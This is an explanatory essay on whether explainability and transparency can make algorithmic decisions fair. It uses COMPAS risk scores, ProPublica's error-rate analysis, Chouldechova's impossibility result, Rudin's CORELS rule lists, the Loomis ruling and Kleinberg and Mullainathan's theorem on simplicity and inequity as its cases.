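# Can explainability and transparency make AI systems fair?

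## What it would mean for explanation to secure fairness

Explainability is the degree to which people can obtain understandable reasons for what an artificial intelligence (AI) system does. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such systems treat individuals and groups justly. Both subjects concern programs that learn patterns from past records and then help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, medical care or release from jail. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes them as "two largely independent research fields", but policy documents usually pair them. *Beyond XAI* (Pi, 2023) reports that 26 of 28 sets of AI principles that address explainable AI (XAI) also address fairness.

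Many of these programs are black boxes, either because the calculation is too complicated for anyone to understand or because the company that owns it keeps it secret. An applicant rejected by a black box cannot tell whether the reason was income or sex. Some people therefore conclude that decisions will be fair once someone can explain them, or that they cannot be fair until someone does. Critics answer that a system should be judged by whether it works reliably for every group, and that explaining it is at best one way of finding out. Who is right depends largely on what "explanation" and "fair" mean, and each word has several meanings.

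### Disclosure, simple models and after-the-fact explanations

Transparency is the disclosure of facts about a system, such as its use, data, code, rules or test results, whether or not anyone can understand them. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), similarly defines transparency as the extent to which information about a system and its outputs is available to the people who deal with it. What disclosure reveals depends on who receives it. If a bank publishes the millions of numbers inside a neural network (a model made of many simple connected calculations), a researcher can run the model and probe it, but a loan applicant learns nothing. A table of error rates by group doesn't show how the model works, but it gives a regulator the information needed to spot a disparity.

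An interpretable model is simple enough for a person to follow its whole calculation. A lender's model might, for example, refuse anyone whose debts exceed 40 percent of income or who missed two payments in the past year. The applicant, the loan officer and a judge can each work out the result by hand. Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that decisions with serious consequences should rest on such models. She denies that simplicity usually reduces accuracy, at least where the data are in well-organised tables with meaningful entries.

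A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces afterwards. The most common kind is feature importance, a number for how much one input contributed to the output. LIME and SHAP are the two best-known tools for calculating it. Another kind is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a change that would have reversed the decision, such as an extra $3,000 of income. Both kinds can give an applicant something to act on, but they may not match what the model computed.

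Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model everywhere, one could discard the model and use the explanation instead. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90 percent of cases is misleading in the other 10 percent, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that matched every output could misdescribe how the model produces them. Rudin imagines a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal record. In the data she has worked with, both are correlated with race, so a separate method could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule about race, although the model never uses race. Race is a protected attribute, a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids discrimination. Age and criminal record are proxies for race, which means they are inputs that carry information about a protected attribute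 because they are correlated with it.

Two newer kinds of system blur these distinctions. Many language models write a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning text, before they answer. This text looks like the visible reasoning of an interpretable model, but the answer may not depend on it, so the doubt about post-hoc explanations applies here too. A neurosymbolic system combines a neural network with explicit symbols, rules or logical reasoning. In lending, a network might read the figures from an applicant's payslips, and a written rule might use them to decide the application. Anyone can inspect the rule, but how the network reads the payslips remains opaque.

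*Explainable AI Policy*, a paper from the Centre for International Governance Innovation, criticises guidance on the subject because policy makers often fail to ask which sort of explanation they are getting. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, uses the term even more broadly. Its guidance *What goes into an explanation?* lists six main types, including a "fairness explanation", which covers the steps taken to keep decisions unbiased and whether the system treated a given person equitably. An organisation can honestly supply this only if it has already tested for unfairness. In a sense this broad, the claim that explanation reveals unfairness is true almost by definition. The claim worth testing uses the narrower sense, in which an explanation gives the reasons for an output.

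### Fair outcomes and fair procedures

Outcome fairness concerns how decisions and errors are distributed across groups, or across similar individuals. Whether outcomes count as fair can depend on the measure used, as an invented example shows. A lender's model flags the applicants it predicts will default, and the lender refuses everyone flagged. One hundred people apply from each of two groups, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would default. A group's base rate is the proportion of its members who have the trait in question, so the base rate of default is 50% in group A and 20% in group B.

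| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would default, refused (correct) | 40 | 16 |
| Would default, approved (wrong) | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay, refused (wrong) | 10 | 4 |
| Would repay, approved (correct) | 40 | 76 |
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |

Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions. The lender approves 50 of the 100 applicants in group A and 80 of the 100 in group B, so it misses parity by 30 percentage points. The false positive rate is the share of people without the predicted trait who are wrongly flagged, which here means the share of applicants who would have repaid but were refused. It is 20 percent in group A (10 out of 50) and 5 percent in group B (4 out of 80), so a reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be refused. But the lender can reply that its refusals are equally reliable in both groups, because 20 percent of the refused applicants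 in each would have repaid (10 out of 50 in group A and 4 out of 20 in group B). When base rates differ, no model can equalise all three measures unless it never refuses a good borrower. This conflict is central to the dispute over COMPAS, a risk score that American courts use.

All of this arithmetic works even if the model is a black box. It requires each applicant's group, decision and eventual outcome, but not the reasons for the decision. In real lending, the outcomes are hard to get because nobody observes whether a refused applicant would have repaid. Suppose the model is the simple debt rule from earlier, and the lender prints it on every application form. The numbers in the table would stay the same, even though every applicant would understand the rule.

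Procedural fairness concerns how someone makes a decision, including whether the person affected can contest it. *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the example of hiring, where a procedure may be unfair if changing an applicant's race would change the result, or even if race is an input at all. Research on workplaces and courts has long used a richer notion. Leventhal (1980) named six components: consistency, accuracy, ethicality, representativeness, suppression of bias and correctability. *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI* (Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues, 2024) observes that explanation methods may sometimes help suppress bias, but that correctability needs something like an appeals process.

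A model can follow a fair procedure and still produce unfair outcomes. *Procedural Fairness in Machine Learning* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) presents a measure of procedural fairness that pairs similar people from two groups, computes feature importance for each person, and tests whether the two sets of scores differ. A result near 1 means no detectable difference. On a Dutch dataset of 60,420 records, a model trained only on inputs with little correlation with sex scored 1.000. Yet its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 0.140, above the limit of 0.10 that the researchers had adopted for a fair outcome. The measure also has the weaknesses of the post-hoc scores it uses, and it covers only whether the model's reasoning is consistent, not whether anyone can appeal.

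Explanation seems most obviously necessary when people appeal decisions. Pi reports that many scholars treat an explanation as a prerequisite for contesting a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) argues that a person needs only evidence of a serious possibility of error that ought to trigger a review. This evidence does not have to concern the model's internal logic, partly because some errors arise elsewhere. For example, an applicant who discovers that the lender recorded the wrong salary can appeal without knowing how the model weighs salaries.

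### How strongly researchers make the claim

Few researchers would say outright that explaining a system makes it fair, but some come close. In *Explainable AI is Responsible AI*, Baker and Xiang (2023) review the literature and propose a framework with six pillars: fairness, robustness, transparency, accountability, privacy and safety. Earlier frameworks had listed explainability as a pillar, but Baker and Xiang make it the foundation of all six. They write that explainable AI can "ensure" fairness, which would make it sufficient for fairness, and that responsible AI could not exist without it, which would make it necessary for responsible AI.

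Baker and Xiang's case on fairness starts from the premise that developers cannot correct a bias until they have identified it. Explanation tools are well suited to identifying bias. If SHAP or LIME shows that gender contributed most to the refusal of a home loan, developers have found something to correct. This is sensible, but other tools can identify bias too. In one study that Baker and Xiang cite, researchers trained models to predict reoffending by juveniles and used LIME alongside ordinary fairness measures. LIME showed that the models relied on fixed characteristics such as sex and nationality, and Baker and Xiang call these explanations essential to revealing the bias. But a comparison of error rates, not LIME, showed that the models were more likely to mislabel men and foreigners as future reoffenders. That comparison uses the same arithmetic as the loan table. LIME supplied a probable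 cause, which the researchers could check by training models without the fixed characteristics, as they also did.

A better example for their side is a prototype for loan decisions. Its users could see how much each input counted, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and suggest new weights. When the developers fed those weights back into the model, its outcomes became more equal on a standard measure. Explanation led to a correction, but users also had the power to alter the model. The developers warned that users might introduce their own biases.

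Deck and colleagues wanted to know how common this reasoning was and what it was based on. They searched the Scopus database and a preprint server for articles on both XAI and fairness in AI, and by September 2022 had 1,003 records. After they removed duplicates, non-English texts, items that were not papers and anything from before 2016, 825 remained. They read the abstracts and kept 300. They could obtain 183 of these in full, and 122 of those made an explicit claim about how explanation relates to fairness. They found 53 more by checking the works these articles cited and the works that cited them, for a total of 175. They then sorted the claims by hand until seven types covered them all.

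| Claim about explanation | What it is supposed to do | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| It helps achieve fairness in general | Unspecified | Fairness has several meanings, some of them in conflict |
| It lets people report on measurable fairness | Observe | Low importance for sex or race does not show equal outcomes, because of proxies and differing base rates |
| It lets people trace the sources of unfairness | Observe | The analysis needs a prior definition of fairness, and often strong causal assumptions |
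| It lets people reduce unfairness | Change the system | Ignoring sex or race can increase bias where an input predicts differently in different groups |
| It informs human judgement of fairness | Observe | The organisation under scrutiny often chooses the explanation |
| It makes people see a system as fairer | Change opinions | People may come to trust an unfair system |
| It lets people apply their own ideas of fairness | Change the system or its decisions | Popular tools do not show users which decisions to override |

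The middle column follows the survey's distinction between an epistemic role for explanation, which is to let people observe how fair a system is, and a substantial role, which is to change how fair it is. Much of the confusion in the field comes from conflating the two. A bank that learns from a feature importance score that its model relies on a proxy for race has observed something. To make the model fairer, it still has to decide whether the reliance is wrong, find a remedy, accept the trade-offs and check the result. Making people see a system as fairer is an odder goal, since an explanation can achieve it without changing the system. The survey favours calibrated perceptions, where people see a system as fair only when it is fair.

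They conclude overall that claims in this literature are often vague, often give no moral reason why a given pattern counts as unfair, and often expect XAI methods to do things they cannot. They quote a much-cited 2020 review by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues that treats explainability as "the capacity to reach and guarantee fairness", and a text by Leslie that calls understanding a system's inner workings "a precondition for ensuring their safety and fairness". The survey cannot show how common such optimism is among researchers at large, because it included only articles that made a claim on the subject, and they could not obtain 117 of the 300 articles they sought. Its main search also ended before the current generation of language models. Vague claims of this kind still appear, though. *A Framework for Generating Artificial Datasets* (2025), a paper about concepts of position, mentions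 in passing that explainability should lead to "fairer decisions", without specifying which decisions or how.

### Four claims and what would refute them

Deck and colleagues ask anyone who links explanation to fairness to name the method, the kind of fairness, the mechanism and the person who benefits. Once these are specified, the debate reduces to four claims. Testing any of them requires choosing a standard of fairness in advance. Otherwise, one could call the lender above fair or unfair at will by picking the measure that gives the desired result.

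The strongest claim is that explanation is sufficient for fairness, so any system that people can understand is fair. A single system would refute this if its data and rules were open, its critics understood them correctly, and its outcomes still failed the agreed standard. The debt rule printed on the application form is a hypothetical example, but whether real ones exist is still an open question. A defender could instead make the causal claim that explanation leads people to fix whatever unfairness they find. Refuting that would take a history of what happened after the explanation, showing that everyone saw the unfairness and it either persisted or ended for an unrelated reason.

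Whether explanation is necessary for fairness depends on the standard of fairness. If the standard is a fair outcome, explanation is not necessary, because an auditor can find a disparity in a black box by counting decisions, and a developer can remove it without explaining the model's decisions. Deck and colleagues note that error rates can show that a system meets a group standard without any XAI. NIST holds that a transparent system is not necessarily fair but that an opaque one is difficult to check. This supports disclosure more than explanation, since an auditor who counts decisions needs access to records. If the standard is a fair procedure, and a fair procedure includes giving reasons to the person affected, then some explanation is necessary by definition. It remains open whether those reasons have to describe how the model works internally.

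On the modest view, explanation helps but is neither sufficient nor necessary for fairness. A good way to test this view is to compare the same people or the same method with and without the explanation, and preferably also to compare the explanation with a plain test of outcomes. Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, ran comparisons of this sort on models that label online comments as toxic or harmless. They swapped words that name a group, such as "black" for "white", and recorded how much the model's probability changed. This directly measured unequal treatment for each comment. They then checked whether 16 variants of post-hoc explanation picked out the same comments as this measure did.

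In this setting, the best explanation variants helped to find individual cases of bias. Across one model's 4,000 predictions on comments mentioning race, swapping the group words moved the predicted probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half where the explanation gave those words the most weight, against 0.09 in the other half. Penalising reliance on group words during training also narrowed several of the gaps between groups. But explanations did poorly at picking the fairest of several models. No variant consistently matched the simpler method of running the swap test on a sample of comments, and the explanations often took more computing. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a 48-person experiment on parole in which explanations of an AI's bias led people to make fairer decisions without significantly reducing their tendency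 to defer to the AI.

The critics claim that robustness and wider trustworthiness deserve priority. Robustness is how well a system maintains its performance when inputs, populations or conditions change. The usual threat is distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it receives in use, as when a lender trains a model on city applicants and then opens branches in farming districts. Trustworthiness covers the properties that justify relying on a system, usually including accuracy, robustness, fairness, safety and accountability. NIST's diagram of these properties has "valid and reliable" at the base, where Baker and Xiang put explainability. Baker and Xiang argue that explanation also supports robustness, and cite a malware detector whose accuracy on unseen data improved when its developers used SHAP scores in training.

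The critics' claim is about priorities, so refuting it takes evidence about what each kind of effort achieves. Evidence that systems that hold up well under new conditions are often unfair would weaken the claim. For example, a model that rejects 20 percent of good borrowers in group A and 5 percent in group B, every year and in every branch, is robust but unfair. The critics can reply that a system should have to perform well for each group separately, and NIST does allow for breaking accuracy results down by segments of the data. They would find it harder to answer a case in which a system passed such tests for every group but predicted the wrong thing, such as arrests when the court cares about crimes, and someone discovered the fault only because they could follow the system's reasons.

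## COMPAS risk scores and the simple models proposed to replace them

American courts use COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Northpointe, the company that sells it, is now called Equivant. According to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, a paper on risk tools in criminal justice, COMPAS dates from the 1990s and uses the answers to 137 questions, such as whether a defendant's parents ever went to jail and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. It returns scores from 1 to 10, with 1 to 4 counted as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high.

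Northpointe publishes a guide to COMPAS scores but treats the weights behind them as a trade secret. COMPAS is therefore a black box because it is proprietary, not because it is complicated. Experts designed it from surveys, without any standard machine-learning method, and Rudin infers from its documentation that it would be interpretable if the company released it. This makes COMPAS a useful test of what disclosure could achieve.

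### What ProPublica counted

In May 2016 the investigative newsroom ProPublica published a study of COMPAS in Broward County, Florida, and explained its method in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Its journalists used a public records request to obtain the scores of all 18,610 people the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They kept the 11,757 people scored before trial, because the county mainly uses COMPAS to decide whom to release at that stage. They matched these people by name and date of birth to about 80,000 criminal records from the county clerk's website. They counted a person as reoffending if police arrested them within two years for a new offence other than a traffic ticket or some municipal violations, and they treated any score above "low" as a flag.

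| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended, flagged (correct) | 1,369 | 505 |
| Reoffended, not flagged (wrong) | 532 | 461 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged (wrong) | 805 | 349 |
| Did not reoffend, not flagged (correct) | 990 | 1,139 |
| All defendants with two years of records | 3,696 | 2,454 |

Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23 percent of white defendants (349 of 1,488). Among those who did reoffend, it had failed to flag 28 percent of Black defendants and 48 percent of white defendants.

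The journalists needed scores, races and arrest records for this analysis, but not the model. Shortly before publication, Northpointe gave them the basics of its formula, which includes education and employment, but ProPublica reported that the company withheld the specific calculations.

The count has weaknesses. In a random sample of 400 cases, the journalists found that 3.75 percent had errors in matching people to records. A more serious problem is that an arrest is not the same as a crime. ProPublica quotes researchers on another risk score who suggested that bias within the justice system may distort measurements of "true" recidivism. If police arrest Black residents more readily for the same conduct, the outcome data contain that bias, and neither an error table built on those data nor the weights inside COMPAS would reveal it. A simpler disclosure helps here: the definition of the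 outcome, which both Northpointe and ProPublica supplied.

Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Of the people COMPAS flagged, 63 percent of Black defendants (1,369 of 2,174) and 59 percent of white defendants (505 of 854) went on to reoffend, so a flag predicted reoffending about equally well for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, calls this property predictive parity. Flores and colleagues, who also criticized ProPublica, found that COMPAS satisfied a related property called calibration, which requires that people with the same score be equally likely to reoffend, whatever their group.

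Northpointe and ProPublica both described the same data correctly. A judge has reason to want predictive parity, since without it the same flag would be stronger evidence against some defendants than others. A defendant who will not reoffend has more reason to care about the false positive rate.

### Why no score could satisfy both

Chouldechova showed that the disagreement follows from arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, the share of its members who reoffend. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the score misses, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

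In a group of N people, pN will reoffend, and the score correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying these two quantities gives the number of wrong flags. Dividing that by the (1 − p)N people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a PPV of 0.6 and an FNR of 0.35 in two groups of 1,000 people, with base rates of 0.5 and 0.4. A PPV of 0.6 means two wrong flags for every three correct ones.

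| | Base rate 0.5 | Base rate 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 400 |
| Correctly flagged (65 percent of reoffenders) | 325 | 260 |
| Wrongly flagged | 217 | 173 |
| Will not reoffend | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 43 percent | 29 percent |

The score performs identically in both groups on two measures and must therefore differ on the third. A designer can choose which measure differs. If the score had a false negative rate of 35 percent and a false positive rate of 29 percent in both groups, then 69 percent of flagged people in the first group would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in the second, and the score would fail Northpointe's standard. As in the loan example, the conflict arises because the base rates differ, which in the Broward data were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

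Some critics had blamed the gap on ProPublica's low cutoff and proposed counting only scores above 7. Chouldechova found that a substantial imbalance remained at that cutoff. Her result also applies to untested cutoffs and to any kind of score, whether it comes from a secret questionnaire, a neural network, a three-line rule or a judge's hunch, because the formula does not depend on how the score is produced. Publishing the weights of COMPAS could not remove the conflict between the measures, though it might help people argue about which one to relax.

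How much the gap matters depends on what a court does with a flag. Chouldechova considers a policy that gives flagged defendants a longer penalty and everyone else a shorter one. The difference between two groups' average penalties is then the gap in their chances of being flagged multiplied by the difference between the two penalties. If the penalties were three years and one year, then at the Broward rates Black defendants who were not going to reoffend would get penalties about five months longer, on average, than white defendants who were not. Some agencies instead use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. A false positive may then bring an undeserved benefit, so the same error rates would need to be judged differently.

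ProPublica also tried to explain the scores, with less success. The journalists fitted a regression, a statistical model that estimates the separate contribution of each factor. They estimated that Black defendants were 45 percent more likely to get a higher score than white defendants of the same sex and age group with similar criminal records and the same later behaviour. *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2018) argues that the journalists mistook the effect of age for an effect of race.

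Their argument rests on a partial reconstruction of COMPAS. According to its documentation, only a person's current age and age at first arrest can lower the raw score. Someone arrested for the first time, with the least risky answer to every other question, should therefore have the lowest possible score for their age. The documentation also states that the score changes linearly with age, so these lowest scores should form a straight line when plotted against age. In the Broward data, however, the lowest general scores drop by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

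Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so a regression that handles age badly can make some of age's effect look like an effect of race. Rudin and colleagues say that ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age, but ProPublica's published table uses three age bands. These are also crude, because they treat a 26-year-old and a 44-year-old alike. When Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of age's effect from the COMPAS scores and tried to predict the remainder, adding information about race hardly helped. With one method, it reduced the typical error only from 0.520 to 0.506. They conclude that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but they cannot confirm this without the formula.

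*In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning for Criminal Recidivism* (2020) goes further and states that ProPublica's findings "were not validated". That is too broad for the error rates, which ProPublica found by counting outcomes and which held up when Chouldechova recalculated them from the same data. The criticism is fair to the regression, a post-hoc explanation whose finding probably has not held up. Secrecy was part of the problem, because anyone with the formula could have checked how COMPAS treats age.

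### Rules short enough to memorise

Rudin would replace COMPAS with a model that needs no reconstruction. Her main example comes from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that learns short lists of if-then rules from data. Using the Broward records, it produced this model:

1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
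3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

A user goes down the list and stops at the first rule that fits. CORELS chose this list from an enormous number of possible lists by minimising the sum of the share of past cases that the list gets wrong and a fixed penalty for each rule. If the penalty is 0.01, a further rule has to reduce the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included.

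Checking every possible list would take far too long, so CORELS builds lists one rule at a time and calculates limits on how good any completion of a partial list could be. When it can prove that no completion would beat the best list found so far, it skips them all. It also discards lists containing rules that cover too few people to be worth including. *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that CORELS usually found the best list within seconds and proved that it was the best in about ten minutes. On the datasets tested, the lists were as accurate as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

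According to Rudin, the four lines above have true and false positive rates similar to those of COMPAS on the Broward data. Dressel and Farid had already matched the accuracy of COMPAS with an even smaller model, which used only a person's age and number of previous convictions. According to *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, Dressel and Farid also had 400 participants recruited online each read 50 short descriptions of real defendants and guess who would commit another crime within two years. The participants were right 62 percent of the time, against 65 percent for COMPAS.

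These comparisons undermine the usual defence of secrecy, that it protects something valuable. They also show that COMPAS is easy to match. Rudin makes the broader claim that standard machine-learning methods predict reoffending no better than interpretable ones, across several datasets and definitions of reoffending. She proposes a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require sellers to report how accurate an interpretable model is on the same task. Companies might respond that they will not invest in models they have to give away. Rudin and colleagues concede that COMPAS took years of research and that protecting such work is normally reasonable, but they note that academics already build equally good models at no cost to the courts.

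Because of its first rule, the short CORELS list predicts that a 19-year-old man with no record will reoffend and that a 19-year-old woman with no record will not. Sex is a protected attribute, and anyone who reads the rule can object to its use. Rudin and colleagues' first argument for transparency is that people can debate the fairness of an open model more easily than that of a secret one, whichever definition of fairness they prefer. But CORELS minimises only errors and the length of the list, so researchers have to add equality between groups as a separate requirement, as *Learning Fair Rule Lists* (2019) does by building on CORELS.

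Rudin and colleagues also consider a model that uses only age, the most transparent useful predictor they could think of, and find it as "unfair" as COMPAS on ProPublica's measure. They offer this as a reason to doubt the measure, since few people object in principle to considering a defendant's age. The result also counts against the idea that explanation is sufficient for fairness. If the agreed standard is equal error rates, the age-only model fails it, even though a child could understand how the model works.

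### Errors that defendants cannot trace

Rudin's stronger argument is about procedure. COMPAS needs many inputs, and clerks sometimes mistype them. If one entry in a hundred is wrong and the errors are independent, a form with 137 entries has about a 75 percent chance of containing at least one mistake, compared with about 3 percent for a form with three entries. Two people with identical histories may therefore get different scores because of a typing error.

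Rudin and colleagues looked for signs of this in Broward County and found people who had very low scores despite long or serious criminal records. One man whose record included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery had a score of 1. The few factors that can lower a score did not seem to explain this, so either someone had entered his data wrongly or COMPAS had left out part of his record. They could not tell which without the formula and the original inputs. Their own data was also incomplete, which may explain some of the odd scores.

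In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court addressed what a defendant may demand to know about a risk score used in sentencing. Prosecutors had accused Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to the lesser charges of fleeing an officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included COMPAS scores that rated him a high risk on all three scales. It also included a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether to imprison someone. The trial judge cited the scores, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

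Loomis argued that he had a constitutional right to be sentenced on accurate information, and that he could not check the accuracy of a score whose workings were secret. An expert witness for the defence said the court did not know whether COMPAS was comparing Loomis with people from Wisconsin, New York or California. Loomis also objected to being sentenced on group data and to the use of gender.

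The court unanimously ruled against him. It accepted that the scores did not reveal how COMPAS had calculated them, but found that he could still challenge them. His report listed 21 questions and answers, including that police had arrested him 12 times, and he could check these against his own history. He could also argue that other facts showed the scores to be wrong. The trial judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS, and the higher court held that a score may inform a sentence as long as it is not the deciding factor. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the developer of COMPAS had said he did not design it for sentencing.

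The court did require every future report with a COMPAS score to carry four warnings:

- The company has invoked trade secrecy to withhold how it weighs the factors.
- The score compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it for Wisconsin.
- Some studies have raised the question whether it disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- Such tools need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

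Two of these warnings are about robustness. The third draws partly on ProPublica's analysis, published seven weeks before the ruling. The four warnings give a judge reasons for caution, but none explains an individual score or indicates how far, or in which direction, to adjust it.

Glenn Rodríguez's case shows what is missing from the court's reasoning. Rodríguez, a prisoner, was refused parole after a mistake on his COMPAS form, which he noticed only afterwards. According to Rudin and colleagues, he could not get the decision changed because he could not show that the wrong answer had affected his score. He could check his answers, which the court thought sufficient for Loomis, but he did not know how COMPAS weighted them. With the CORELS list, he could have corrected the entry and worked out the new result in a few seconds.

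This suggests that proving an error mattered requires recalculating the result, with either the rule itself or at least someone obliged to rerun it. That is a narrower claim than "explanation makes decisions fair". A general account of which factors usually count would not have helped Rodríguez, and an open rule only makes errors easier to find. Rudin and colleagues describe a California case in which officials used a very simple scoring system. Someone entered a defendant's criminal history as far shorter than it was, the court released him before trial, and he killed a bystander.

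### When simplifying a model costs both accuracy and equity

Rudin's argument assumes that a short rule gives up nothing important. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) prove that under certain conditions such a rule gives up both accuracy and equity. They question the common belief that a simple rule gains fairness in exchange for any accuracy it loses.

Their model describes any process that ranks applicants and accepts them from the top until it fills a quota. Each applicant has a set of features, such as having savings or not, and belongs to either an advantaged or a disadvantaged group. The theorem needs the following assumptions:

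- Each applicant has a true score for suitability, which depends only on the features. Two people with the same features are equally suitable, whatever their group.
- Of any two combinations of features, the one with the higher true score has a larger ratio of advantaged to disadvantaged people. The disadvantaged group therefore becomes relatively scarcer at every step up the scale.
- No two averages happen to coincide exactly.
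- A simple rule sorts people into categories by looking at some features and ignoring others, as a short decision tree does. Everyone in a category receives its true average score, and at least one category mixes people whose true scores differ.

Efficiency is the average true score of the people accepted, and equity is the share of them from the disadvantaged group. The theorem is that every simple rule has a more complicated alternative that is at least as efficient and as equitable at every quota, and better on both at some quota.

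For example, a hypothetical lender has 200 applicants, half from each group, and can make 50 loans. Each applicant's true score is their chance of repaying.

| Features | Chance of repayment | Advantaged applicants | Disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady job and savings | 95% | 40 | 10 |
| Steady job, no savings | 70% | 30 | 20 |
| Savings, no steady job | 60% | 20 | 30 |
| Neither | 30% | 10 | 40 |

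Suppose that the lender simplifies by asking only about jobs. One hundred people have a steady job, with an average chance of repayment of 82.5 percent, and the lender picks 50 of them at random. On average 30 percent of the loans go to disadvantaged applicants. The ten disadvantaged people who have both a job and savings are among the safest borrowers available, but the rule gives them no way to show it. If the lender serves those ten first and draws the other 40 borrowers at random from the remaining job-holders, average repayment rises to 83.9 percent and the disadvantaged share to 38 percent. (The example needs tiny adjustments to break exact ties.)

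The general proof uses the same method. Some category always contains either disadvantaged people who are better than its average or advantaged people who are worse. Ranking a few of them separately from the rest of the category improves both measures.

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's other main result is that simplifying a model can give a lender an incentive to use group membership. Knowing an applicant's group doesn't improve the lender's predictions of repayment when it uses both features, but it does when the lender ignores savings, because advantaged job-holders are more likely to have savings. Their average chance of repayment is 84.3 percent, compared with 78.3 percent for disadvantaged job-holders. A lender interested only in repayment would therefore do better to put advantaged job-holders first, and all 50 loans would go to them.

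| How the lender allocates 50 loans | Average chance of repayment | Share going to disadvantaged applicants |
|---|---|---|
| By job only | 82.5% | 30% |
| By job, after first serving disadvantaged people with a job and savings | 83.9% | 38% |
| By job and group, to maximise repayment | 84.3% | 0% |
| By job and savings, ignoring group | 95% | 20% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan connect this to a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop employers from asking applicants about criminal records. The laws were meant to help people with convictions, but racial disparities in callbacks grew after they took effect. Employers who could no longer see a record may have guessed at it from race.

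The last row of the table shows a limit of the theorem. Using all the relevant features and ignoring group is by far the most accurate policy, yet it gives disadvantaged applicants fewer loans than the simple rule does. Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge this effect in an example of their own. They prove that some more complicated rule beats the simple one on both accuracy and loans to disadvantaged applicants, but they don't prove that the most accurate model does, let alone that any particular neural network will.

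The better rule in the example also treats people differently by group. It ranks an advantaged applicant with a job and savings below a disadvantaged applicant with the same qualifications. Where group means race or sex, the law may forbid this. Kleinberg and Mullainathan reply that in many settings institutions may openly consider the groups involved, such as people from poor districts, and that legislators should know what is lost by prohibiting it. This is a reasonable answer for a college that wants to widen its intake, but it is harder to apply to sentencing.

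The theorem can also fail if disadvantage takes a milder form. Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct a case in which the disadvantaged group has the lower average score (0.174 against 0.182) but has more of the very best applicants. A simple rule based on one feature and group then ranks disadvantaged applicants ahead of advantaged ones with the same feature, and no other rule improves on it in both respects. They do not know exactly how strong the disadvantage must be for their result to hold. They also leave open whether it extends to linear models, which add up weighted factors. Many scoring systems work this way, including COMPAS, according to its documentation.

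The result may apply to Rudin's proposal, but it does not refute it. A general version covers any rule that sorts people into categories without looking at their group, provided its other assumptions hold, and the CORELS list is such a rule when the group is race. But the theorem compares simple rules with rules that could be designed if everyone's true score were known. Courts have only records of past arrests, and according to Rudin, more complicated models have not predicted better on those records. If the ignored features carry no extra information, leaving them out is not a simplification in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense and does not make the rule worse. They also measure equity by the share of places a group receives, so the theorem does not settle how a simple rule would affect the error rates that ProPublica compared. The theorem is mainly useful as a warning that someone has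 to measure what a particular simplification makes worse, and for whom.

### A readable credit model that was still unequal

In *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, Alcarva (2026) compared a readable model with a neural network and with gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees. The readable model was a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. The data were 20,000 anonymised applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 percent of borrowers defaulted within a year.

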